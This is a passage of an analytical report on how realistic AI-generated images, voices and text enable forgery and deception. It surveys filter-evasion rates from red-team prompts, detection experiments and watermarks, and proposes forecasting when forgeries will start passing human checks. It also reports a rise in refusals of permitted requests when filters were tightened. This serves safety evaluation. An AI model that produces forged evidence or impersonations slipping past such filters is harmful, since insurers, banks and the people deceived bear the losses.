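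The ban's recitals still exclude "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions", even degrading ones of recognisable people. They also exclude partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts, which seems to leave out many of the Grok bikini pictures. A separate clause prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive.

Whether a company can legally supply an AI system depends heavily on its safeguards. A system built to make the prohibited images is illegal. A general-purpose system is also illegal if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them. A supplier with good enough safeguards can therefore offer a highly realistic generator, while a supplier with none could break the law even if its generator is less realistic. This emphasis on safeguards seems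 right after Grok.

The prohibition on using such systems again applies to deployers, so someone who makes an image for private purposes may not be covered, though other criminal laws may apply. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. She argues that the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, should already have helped to prevent the Grok scandal. That law also has the advantage of applying regardless of how realistic each picture is.

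None of the three definitions covers a politician who calls a genuine recording fake. They would also exclude the edited speech that ended the Jakarta governor's career, if someone made the same cut today with ordinary editing software.

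## What developers have done as realism rose

Developers decide who can use a generator and which requests to refuse before any law applies to the fakes it produces. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI accompanied these decisions about its text models with published experiments on how convincing their output was. For image, voice and video generators, developers have mostly published figures on how well their filters work.

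### GPT-2's credibility scores

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI built four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI released only the smallest version in February 2019 because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse. It released the others one at a time over nine months and studied the risks between releases.

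Two outside researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, measured how credible people found stories written by the three larger versions. Each version continued the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean ship, and 200 people each read one of the stories. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant.

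OpenAI wrote that this small gain made it "more inclined to release" the largest model, which it released in November. That reasoning works if harm rises in proportion to credibility. If harm instead rises sharply once fakes are realistic enough, a small gain could be the one that lets them pass a check they used to fail. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could also approve ten small steps and end up with a model far more convincing than any it would have approved at once.

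The scores also lack a comparison with real journalism, which an earlier experiment included. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. When OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model, it said this result had made it more cautious.

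Withholding the largest model also protected the public less over time. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues concede that once the company had published a smaller model and described how it worked, determined people could build the rest themselves.

### GPT-3 and the fall towards chance

OpenAI tested whether people could tell news articles generated by GPT-3 from real ones. In the test, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), models of eight sizes wrote articles of about 200 words for 25 headlines from a news website, and nobody hand-picked the outputs. About 80 Americans per model then read a mix of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. To check that readers were paying attention, the researchers had another group judge articles from a deliberately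 bad model.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately bad model | 86% | 83–90% |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% |

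Accuracy fell unevenly as the models grew. More than half of the fall came between the two smallest models, and people then did better on the 760-million-parameter model than on the one half its size. Different people judged each model, so differences between the judges may explain some of the unevenness. Accuracy on GPT-3's articles was close to chance, and it stayed at 52% in a second test with articles of about 500 words. Only 12% of answers about GPT-3's most convincing article were correct.

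The paper calls this "a concerning milestone" and predicts that the potential for misuse will grow as the quality of the text improves. Yet OpenAI had been monitoring forums where people discuss fraud and misinformation, and had found no successful use of language models there since GPT-2's release. Talk of misuse mostly followed press coverage.

One reason may have been reliability. If a propaganda bot writes nonsense in 1% of its posts, a person still has to read everything before it goes out, which limits how much the bot can post. The threshold for that kind of misuse depends on the model's worst outputs and can be well above the perceptual threshold. A receipt forger needs only one good picture, so the threshold for forgery depends on the model's best outputs.

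### Voice Engine

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) announced a preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI said it wasn't releasing the model widely because speech that resembles a real person's carries serious risks, especially in an election year, and society needed time to adapt.

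The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They couldn't let their own users create voices. OpenAI also said that any broad release of voice cloning should include a way to verify that speakers had knowingly added their voices and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to imitate. TechCrunch reported that there was no release date and quoted a member of OpenAI's product staff who said the company wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous.

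OpenAI described the speech in the preview as natural-sounding and close to the original speaker, but published no listening test or figure for how many people would mistake a clone for the real person. This makes the decision harder to assess than the one on GPT-2, where readers can disagree with the company's interpretation of the scores.

Voice Engine was already in wide use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a speech service for developers since that November, in both cases with voices based on professional actors. OpenAI had therefore released realistic voices but withheld the ability to clone a chosen person's voice. That restriction is sensible against fraud that needs a particular person's voice, but it does less against a caller pretending to be from a bank's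 security team.

In June 2024, Voice Engine was still "not widely available". OpenAI applied the same policy to GPT-4o, a newer model that could produce speech directly, and limited it to preset voices.

The restraint made almost no difference to a determined fraudster, because ElevenLabs was already selling cheap voice cloning, and the fake Biden calls had gone out two months before the preview. Restricting access can also make little difference when a developer loses control of its own model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

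I wouldn't say that holding Voice Engine back was pointless, though.

A voice-cloning button inside ChatGPT would have reached many people who would never have looked for a specialist service, and the surge of Grok images suggests that easy access can matter more than quality. The preview also gave banks a public warning to stop relying on voice login.

### Image rules that depend on realism

OpenAI released GPT-4o's realistic image generator and based some of its rules on realism. In the generator's March 2025 system card, OpenAI listed photorealism among the new abilities that posed new risks, along with editing uploaded pictures and following detailed instructions.

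One safeguard was a classifier, a program that sorted each uploaded picture into one of three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. A picture showing both an adult and a child was supposed to go in the child group. At launch, users couldn't edit any picture in the child group. They could therefore ask for changes to a cartoon of a child but not to a photograph of one, although the ban on sexual content involving minors covered both.

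OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant images it finds.

| Category | Images in the test | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

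At these rates, the classifier missed about 33 of the 1,113 photorealistic children and wrongly classified about 270 other images as photorealistic children. OpenAI deliberately tuned it to count doubtful cases as children. Some young-looking adults would therefore be unable to edit their own photographs, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for missing so few children.

A rule of this kind requires software to detect whether a picture looks like a photograph, and with 99% recall, such software seems to work well. It doesn't have to determine whether the photograph is genuine, which is much harder.

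OpenAI relaxed another rule at the same time. Its earlier DALL·E generators had tried to block every picture of a public figure. The new one allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, within the company's limits on violent, hateful and sexual material. OpenAI wanted to permit satire, education and political speech. Those are good reasons, but the change also made fake pictures of politicians easier to request just as they became more convincing. The company's content limits don't cover, for example, a picture of a senator at a meeting that never took place, because nothing in it is violent or sexual.

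Stricter filters also block more requests that the rules allow. When OpenAI ran the system on prompts from outside testers who had tried to break it, having the chatbot refuse some requests as well raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%. But the share of allowed requests that the system refused rose from 6% to 14%.

### What the newer image cards measure

Despite their warnings about more convincing deepfakes, OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 mainly test how well the filters work.

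For version 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce forbidden material. Of these, 685 broke the rules. The filters caught 658 of them, leaving 27, or 0.9% of all the images. In a "thinking" mode, where the system reasons before generating an image, 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode. But the filters missed 12.5% of the rule-breaking images in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in the ordinary mode, so the share of all images that broke the rules and got past the filters was about the same.

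In the 2.5 card, OpenAI used a different measure and retested version 2.0 for comparison. The new generator comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The table shows how often a prompt led to a forbidden image that reached the user, as a share of all prompts and of those in the categories closest to forgery and deepfakes.

| Category of prompt | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
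| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other, including fabricated pictures of real people | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

None of the differences between the new versions and the old one is statistically significant. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

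Neither card reports how often people mistake the images for photographs. OpenAI did ask an expert to judge whether images from version 2.0 could help a novice make dangerous substances, and it could similarly have asked claims clerks to judge a set of receipts.

Without a pass rate, a better filter score can hide a rise in harm. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of the forbidden images from the old generator would fool their targets, compared with 60% of those from the new one. At the overall rates for version 2.0 and Sunburst, the share of attempts that both evade the filters and fool someone would rise by a third, from 0.49% to 0.65%, even though the filters let fewer images through.

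A larger problem is that many useful forgeries look harmless. A picture of a dented car or a restaurant receipt breaks no rule by itself, and only the user knows that it will go to an insurer or an employer. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with bullying in the 2025 card, noting that some abuse would be apparent only to its target. The 2.5 results have no separate category for forged documents, so a reader can't tell how the system handles them.

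The product announcements give a better sense of how fidelity has changed, though they describe it only in words. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised greater realism, with more natural lighting and richer textures, and a closer likeness to the people and things in a user's reference photographs.

Version 2.6 followed two months later; it makes pictures 50% faster and can animate them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were creating four billion images a week with the company's tools, up from the three billion it had reported in September. At that rate, one forgery in a million images would mean 4,000 forgeries a week. The summary of the 2.6 system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance, but doesn't mention tests of whether people can recognize the images as AI-generated.

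### Google, ByteDance and Runway

Outside testers have compared other companies' filters. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covered seven leading models, including two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 from the Chinese company ByteDance. On a standard set of image-safety prompts, Google's generator gave safe results 52% of the time and ByteDance's 40%. OpenAI's much better figures don't show that its filters work better, because they come from different prompts and scoring.

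The two generators also failed in different ways. According to *A Safety Report*, Nano Banana Pro often rewrote a risky request and drew something milder, while Seedream either blocked the request or let it through. When a request got past Seedream's filters, the picture tended to be much more disturbing. Making the picture milder works well for gore but doesn't help with a forged receipt, which has no disturbing content to remove.

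An experiment by Tan and colleagues on fake evidence photographs, also conducted outside Google, provides the best evidence of how convincing Nano Banana Pro is. It used only 136 volunteers, so a company of Google's size could easily run a similar one before each release.

In video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists "sharper realism" and synchronized sound among the abilities that required reassessing the risks. Runway's *The Turing Reel* shows that a developer can also test whether people recognize its clips as AI-generated.

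Runway's newer problem is moderating live video generation quickly enough. A company can normally check a finished clip before the user sees it, but with live generation the user is already watching while the check runs. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway's software checks the user's request, then scans frames in under half a second as the video streams, and stops the stream if it finds a problem. The software checks the whole clip again before anyone can download or share it, because frames that look harmless individually may be harmful together.

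This should work reasonably well for nudity or gore. Live impersonation is harder to catch, since a man in a suit talking about an invoice looks harmless in every frame and in the clip as a whole. The clip is fraudulent because he isn't the finance director he appears to be, and a filter could detect that only by recognising the director's face or checking for consent.

### Watermarks and provenance data

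Developers also mark their output so that others can identify it later. In 2025, OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to the images from its new generator. C2PA is an industry standard for recording where an image came from and storing that record with the file. With version 2.0 of the generator, OpenAI added an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image that software can detect. By version 2.5, OpenAI was using SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind.

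Watermarks have the advantage that realism doesn't weaken them. A flawless receipt carries the same watermark as a clumsy one, whereas a detector that looks for flaws has less to find with each new model. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-2. Its detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone, and it expected text from larger models to be even harder to detect. It had earlier estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

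Marks are easy to lose, however. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata, and some websites strip metadata from uploads. A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture, but heavy compression or editing may damage it. OpenAI called the watermark in version 2.0 "robust" but did not report how often it survives heavy compression or editing, and the 2.5 card has no figure for SynthID either.

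Watermarks also help only with images from generators that add them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose that 5% of the receipts an employer receives are forged, that half of the forgeries come from generators that add a watermark, and that software finds the mark in 80% of those. The software would catch 40% of the forgeries, but a receipt that passed the scan would still have about a 3% chance of being forged, compared with 5% before the scan. If forgers learned about the check and changed tools, that small benefit would shrink.

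Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, but it isn't proof of fraud. An honest customer might have used an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph of a cracked screen. The insurer would know that an AI tool had been used on the picture but would still have to find out whether the screen was broken.

Somebody also has to check for the watermark. Watermarks will probably do the most good against forged evidence at insurers, which can scan every photograph automatically before a clerk sees it. OpenAI also watermarks Voice Engine's audio so that it can trace a recording back to its source, but this helps with a phone call only if someone recorded it.

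## Predicting misuse thresholds and testing for them

A developer that measured the pass rate of each new generator could also estimate the pass rate of the next one. If pass rates follow an S-shaped curve, a few measurements near the bottom give a rough idea of where the steep part begins.

### Setting up the test

The first step is to choose one kind of misuse, the aspect of fidelity that still limits it, and the person or system that has to accept the fake. For example, a customer might send an insurer a generated photograph of a cracked phone screen, which a claims reviewer accepts or rejects. This case is specific enough to test, while "insurance fraud" is too broad. Realism probably limits this fraud most, along with consistency between images if the reviewer asks for a second photograph.

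The developer then needs to run the test on working claims reviewers, who know what cracked screens usually look like but have dozens of claims to get through and may get into trouble for refusing honest customers. The most informative test would slip forgeries into their normal queue with the employer's agreement, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. The forgeries should be rare, or the reviewers will start looking for them. The test should also record how many genuine claims the reviewers reject, in case fewer forgeries get through only because the reviewers have become more suspicious.

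Wu and colleagues recommend testing realism, legible text, consistency and editing together, in the workflow where someone will act on the picture. They also want tests to cover a series of edits as well as single prompts, because a forger can repair visible flaws one at a time. For a fair comparison, the tester should have the same limits with every version of the model, such as twenty pictures and five edits, and submit the best result.

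Each round should also reuse some forgeries from earlier versions of the generator. If reviewers accepted 6% of them last year and accept 3% now, the reviewers have become stricter. Without that check, the developer would underestimate how much the generator had improved.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that reviewers accept 2% of the forgeries from version 1 of a generator, 6% from version 2 and 17% from version 3. The gains are 4 and 11 percentage points, which don't suggest an obvious next number. The pattern is clearer in log-odds:

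log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the pass rate and ln is the natural logarithm. If the pass rate follows the S-curve described earlier, its log-odds equal k(q − q0), a straight line, so equal gains in fidelity raise the log-odds by equal amounts.

| Version | Pass rate | Log-odds | Step from the previous version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | −3.89 | |
| 2 | 6% | −2.75 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 17% | −1.59 | 1.17 |
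| 4 (forecast) | 39% | −0.43 | 1.15 |

The two measured steps are nearly equal, so the forecast adds their average to version 3's log-odds and converts the result back to a percentage.

Whether a 39% pass rate is alarming depends on the break-even point. If a successful claim pays $200 and each attempt costs $40, the fraud breaks even at a pass rate of 20%. A fraudster would then lose an average of $6 per attempt with version 3 and make about $38 with version 4.

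The warning level should be far enough below 20% to leave time to respond. If the insurer needs one release cycle to add a new check, the warning level should be one step below break-even in log-odds, which is about 7%. If it needs two cycles, the level should be about 2.4%. With the level at 7%, version 2, at 6%, would not trigger a warning. Version 3 would, and the insurer would then have one release cycle left.

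Three points are very weak evidence for a curve, though. If each figure comes from 200 forgeries, the 2% represents only four acceptances. Sampling error alone then gives a 95% range of roughly 24% to 57% for version 4, even if the log-odds do follow a straight line. The true range would be wider, because a few unusually trusting reviewers could account for many of the acceptances.

The straight line could also be wrong. The pass rate might level off if some reviewers always ask for a repair bill, or version 4 might be a smaller or larger improvement than the last two.

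| Assumption about version 4 | Forecast pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Same improvement as before, no ceiling | 39% |
| Half the improvement | 27% |
| One and a half times the improvement | 54% |
| Same improvement, but pass rates level off at 30% | 25% |
| Same improvement, but pass rates level off at 20% | 19% |

With 200 forgeries per version, the three measurements can't rule out any of these forecasts. The first four are above the break-even point, so the insurer has good reason to prepare. But in the last one the fraud never becomes profitable, so the insurer would have paid for a check it didn't need.

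Version numbers are also a poor measure of progress, because one update may improve a generator much more than another. It would be better to plot pass rates against a separate measure of fidelity, such as the share of letters the generator draws correctly.

A developer should publish a forecast together with its uncertainty range. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has published guidance on statistical models for AI testing. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST found that common benchmark practice often fails to quantify uncertainty adequately.

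### FVH-Bench

The benchmark *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) links the quality of generated images to potential harm across 11 image generators. The researchers sent the generators 669 requests for pictures that could help someone do harm even if they showed nothing shocking, which they call "functional visual harm". Examples include a laboratory certificate that passes unsafe water and a trading-app screen that demands a fee before it releases the customer's money.

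AI agents drafted 750 requests. Five people reviewed each request that passed automated checks, and at least four had to agree that it had a clear harmful purpose. The final set covers five functions: helping someone carry out a harmful action, fabricating evidence, imitating an app or conversation, borrowing the authority of an institution, and making harmful claims persuasive.

The generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests, or about 16 out of 669. Three AI models then scored each picture from 1 to 5 on several measures. Prompt fidelity was how closely the picture matched the request, including its layout and lettering. A cartoon could score a 5 if the request was for a cartoon, so this measure is different from realism. Realised harm was how fully the picture contained the harmful content requested. The table shows six of the 11 generators.

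| Generator | Requests refused | Average prompt fidelity | Average realised harm | Pictures above 4 for realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.73 | 3.68 | 17% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 2.69% | 4.01 | 3.93 | 25% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.09 | 4.37 | 38% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.33 | 4.59 | 62% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.57 | 4.76 | 79% |
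| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.64 | 4.93 | 95% |

Across all 11 generators, the rank correlation between prompt fidelity and realised harm was 0.96, where 1 would mean that the generators ranked in exactly the same order on both. GPT Image 2 refused the most requests but also scored highest on both measures, so its extra refusals made little difference to what a determined user could get.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the two scores overlap by definition. Every request was harmful, so a picture that closely followed its request would nearly always contain harmful content. A generator that left out half the steps in a dangerous leaflet would score lower on both. The same three AI judges gave both scores, so any bias towards a particular generator's style would raise both of its scores.

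Zhu and colleagues compared the AI judges' scores with people's ratings of 300 pictures and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. The correlations are good evidence that the judges applied the scoring rules much as people would. They don't show that the two scores are independent, because the people also gave both scores using the same definitions.

Comparing individual pictures is more useful. After allowing for differences between generators and between requests, Zhu and colleagues found that pictures with better text and data tended to score higher for realised harm, with a correlation of 0.44. Layout was most closely linked to a third score, usability, or how well the picture would serve its harmful purpose. These results fit the idea that poor lettering and layout used to hold back forged documents, though the scores come from the same judges.

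The benchmark also tests different generators at a single point in time, whereas a forecast needs results from successive versions of the same generator. The few generators from the same company don't show a steady trend. At Google, the share of pictures scoring above 4 rose from 25% for the original Nano Banana to 86% for Nano Banana Pro, both from 2025, then fell to 62% for Nano Banana 2, from 2026. At ByteDance, it fell from 59% for Seedream 4.5 to 38% for the newer Seedream 5.0 Lite. Companies release cheaper and faster models alongside their best ones, so the newest isn't always the most capable.

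The last column of the table also makes the rise look steeper than it is. From the lowest generator to the highest, average realised harm increases by about a third, while the share of pictures scoring above 4 increases nearly sixfold. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to scoring cut-offs applies here, because nothing in particular happens when a picture's score passes 4.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure actual harm. The closest substitute is their usability score, where 3 means that a major flaw limits the picture's use and 4 means that only minor flaws remain. Persuasive material had the highest average, at 4.09, and fabricated evidence had the lowest, at 3.57, so many of the fabricated records still had serious problems. Yet the picture format seemed to matter a great deal for fabricated evidence. When people rated 100 pictures against plain-text versions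 of the same requests, the pictures' advantage was largest for fabricated evidence and imitation apps.

FVH-Bench is strong evidence that current generators rarely refuse such requests, but it says very little about where any misuse threshold is.

### What frontier safety frameworks track

Many large developers already use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They set these out in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

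OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has no category for deception, so an image generator could fool every claims reviewer without crossing any of its thresholds.

Even so, the quality of generated images has already led to extra safeguards under this framework. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI tried to make it produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice create dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert examined the results and found a few accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then treated the model as if it had high capability in biology. It wrote a biological safety policy for images and used software to apply it to all user inputs and model outputs.

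The expert judged whether the information was accurate, not whether anyone would mistake the picture for a photograph. But the approach closely resembles the procedure for forged insurance claims, because OpenAI named a misuse, asked a qualified person whether the output was good enough for it, and added safeguards without waiting for a reported case.

OpenAI changed the test for version 2.5. It took questions from its existing language-model tests in biology and cybersecurity, told the image generator to draw a picture showing its working and answer, and graded only the answer. Neither version of the new generator crossed the "high" threshold in either subject, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards as a precaution.

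The newer test is easier to repeat with every release, which would help with forecasting. However, it measures the generator's knowledge of biology, while the expert judged what a novice could do with the picture. A generator with the same knowledge but much clearer diagrams might get the same score and still be more dangerous.

Google DeepMind's method is most similar to forecasting a pass rate. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the company defines the capability at which a misuse could occur and matches it to a test score. It can then forecast when models will reach that score and prepare safeguards in time. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities won't make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. A forecast based on three versions of an image generator needs the same assumption,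 which could fail if image generators learn abruptly, as small language models did in a study by Baherwani and colleagues.

Shah and colleagues limit their method to harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity, because society cannot wait for such harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. This implies that society can learn about lesser harms, such as insurance fraud, from experience.

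That is a good reason to give fraud a lower priority than biological weapons. But experience gives little warning if a fraud stays rare for years and then suddenly becomes profitable. Systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled scams and fraud is also still limited, according to Bengio and colleagues.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering deception. It lists four risks for developers of the most powerful models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could include a fake video meant to mislead a whole population, but probably not faked evidence for a $200 insurance claim. A second EU code, published in June 2026, covers marking and labelling AI-generated content, but Wu and colleagues note that it is voluntary.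 Neither code sets a pass rate at which a developer has to act.

### NIST's testing programme

NIST's GenAI programme, which tests AI generators against AI detectors over several rounds, could be adapted to measure pass rates. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its first trial, in which teams' systems summarised collections of articles. Some generators deceived most of the detectors, while some detectors could recognise text from almost every generator. A test with only one detector could therefore have made the same generator's text seem either easy or impossible to detect, depending on the detector chosen. The detectors also improved from round to round.

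NIST's plan, *GenAI Image Generators Specification* (2025), applied the same idea to pictures of realistic scenes. Teams could submit up to ten pictures for each scene, one of them made from NIST's unaltered description. That would help separate a generator's ordinary output from what a team can get by improving the prompt.

A generator succeeds in this test if it brings a detector's AUC down to 0.5 or below. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random generated picture a higher suspicion score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trial excluded manipulated images of the kind used in deepfakes, so it would not cover a photograph of an undamaged phone edited to show damage, even though editing may be the easiest way to fake a claim.

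NIST's 2026 *GenAI* text challenge adds a measure closer to a pass rate. Each detector must judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text and also predict what share of the public would believe its main message. Some teams will write prompts that produce misleading but believable stories, which others can use to train detectors. NIST plans to consider the highest and the average believability, so the results could apply to both single forgeries and mass-produced fakes.

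NIST lists the text challenge and an image-watermark challenge as ongoing, with image and audio challenges still to come. The programme has the repeated rounds and common test material needed to plot a harm curve. To find a misuse threshold, NIST would also have to recruit people such as claims reviewers and bank staff, because the pictures that fool a detector may not be the ones that fool them.

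### Is tracking worth the trouble?

Tracking harm curves mainly gives institutions time to prepare. An insurer that expects its reviewers to accept a third of forgeries next year can start requiring customers to bring in their broken phones before the fraud becomes profitable. If it waits, it will have to make the same change while losing money. A published pass rate would also have helped banks judge how urgently they needed to follow OpenAI's 2024 advice to phase out voice login.

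Tracking would also help companies choose safeguards that match the misuse. Once a generator can write clean text, training clerks to look for garbled letters wastes money that would be better spent on checking records. Developers could also design filters around what a picture is for. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, existing safety detectors caught only 1.6% to 44% of the harmful pictures. GPT-5.4 caught 63% when given a general safety policy, and 91% when it checked separately for relevant content, real potential for harm, and a design that made the picture usable.

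That last method raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures, but a method with a 1.5% false-alarm rate could produce the same result. OpenAI reports four billion images a week for its tools, and at that volume a 1.5% rate would block about 60 million harmless pictures each week.

One objection is that a new generator may add little risk, because criminals can already download one that is good enough. Wu and colleagues list several powerful models with open weights, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, which can edit pictures and work from up to ten reference images. Suppose insurers' reviewers would accept 30% of the forgeries from an open model and 39% from a new one. Then 1,000 false claims of $200 each would cost insurers $60,000 with the open model and $78,000 with the new one, so the new model would add only $18,000 in losses.

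Measuring marginal risk requires pass rates, which is a reason to test open models as well. Pass rates can differ widely between open and closed models. In Tan and colleagues' experiment on evidence photographs, people accepted 17% of the pictures from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, which has open weights, and just over half of those from Nano Banana Pro. Newer open models may have closed that gap, but only another test would show this. Developers should also compare each generator with a fixed baseline, such as ordinary photo editing. Otherwise, each company could point to a rival's model that is nearly as good, and no release would seem to add much harm.

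AI-generated media has already crossed some thresholds, so there is no point in forecasting them. In 2022, people were close to chance at recognising synthetic portraits, so a warning about fake profile pictures would be years late. Other kinds of misuse have not yet reached their thresholds. In tests by Li and colleagues, listeners took live AI speakers for human at most 31% of the time. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often parents would accept a clone of their child's voice. Even after a threshold has been crossed, researchers can use measurements of how often fakes pass a check to persuade a company to stop relying on it.

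Testing would add little work for an insurer's reviewers. They already process genuine claims, so 200 hidden forgeries would add about two days of work for one person who handles 100 claims a day. Persuading an insurer to take part would be harder, since few companies want to learn, or want their customers to learn, that they pay out on one forgery in six. Testing for every misuse would also be a lot of work for a developer, so it makes sense to start with a few frauds that cause large losses and have a clear checkpoint.

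AI judges could reduce the work by choosing the most promising forgeries, but they shouldn't replace the reviewers. The models that Tan and colleagues tested missed many fakes that people caught.

Published pass rates could also help criminals by showing them which generator to use and which checks are weakest. A developer can limit this by publishing the overall trend and giving the details only to the companies affected. NIST planned to leave team names out of the results of its image trial, which would make it harder to find the most deceptive generator. But outsiders can't check a claim if they don't know which model it is about.

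Publishing how often forgeries pass checks probably helps defenders more than attackers in most cases. An insurance fraudster learns the pass rate by submitting claims and seeing which ones the insurer pays. The insurer never finds out about the forgeries it accepted, so it has much more to gain from a published figure.

### When the test itself is illegal

The law prevents some tests. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explained that developers in the UK could be criminally liable for creating child sexual abuse material, even to test a model's safety. As a result, according to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament, developers can't identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix works.

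The UK has since created a legal route for such tests. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a "Technology Testing Defence" in the Act. It allows a minister to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators made for producing child abuse images, for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. An earlier government announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, gave AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers.

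Ministers widened the proposal while Parliament was debating it. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the broader defence would allow testing for more kinds of harm and help protect adults as well as children. The BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

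The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government, but it doesn't authorise any testers by itself. A minister first has to make regulations, so a developer would be unwise to start testing on the strength of the Act alone. The government's May factsheet doesn't name any approved organisations. *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, a section of the Act that creates a related offence, is labelled "Prospective" in the official text, meaning it is not yet in force.

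These restrictions seriously hinder the testing of safeguards, but they matter much less for harm curves. Abuse imagery does harm whether or not anyone believes it is real, so testers don't need to measure how many people it would fool. Measuring how often the safeguards fail is more useful, and developers can do part of this without making illegal images. OpenAI, for example, measured how reliably its software recognised photorealistic children in uploaded pictures.
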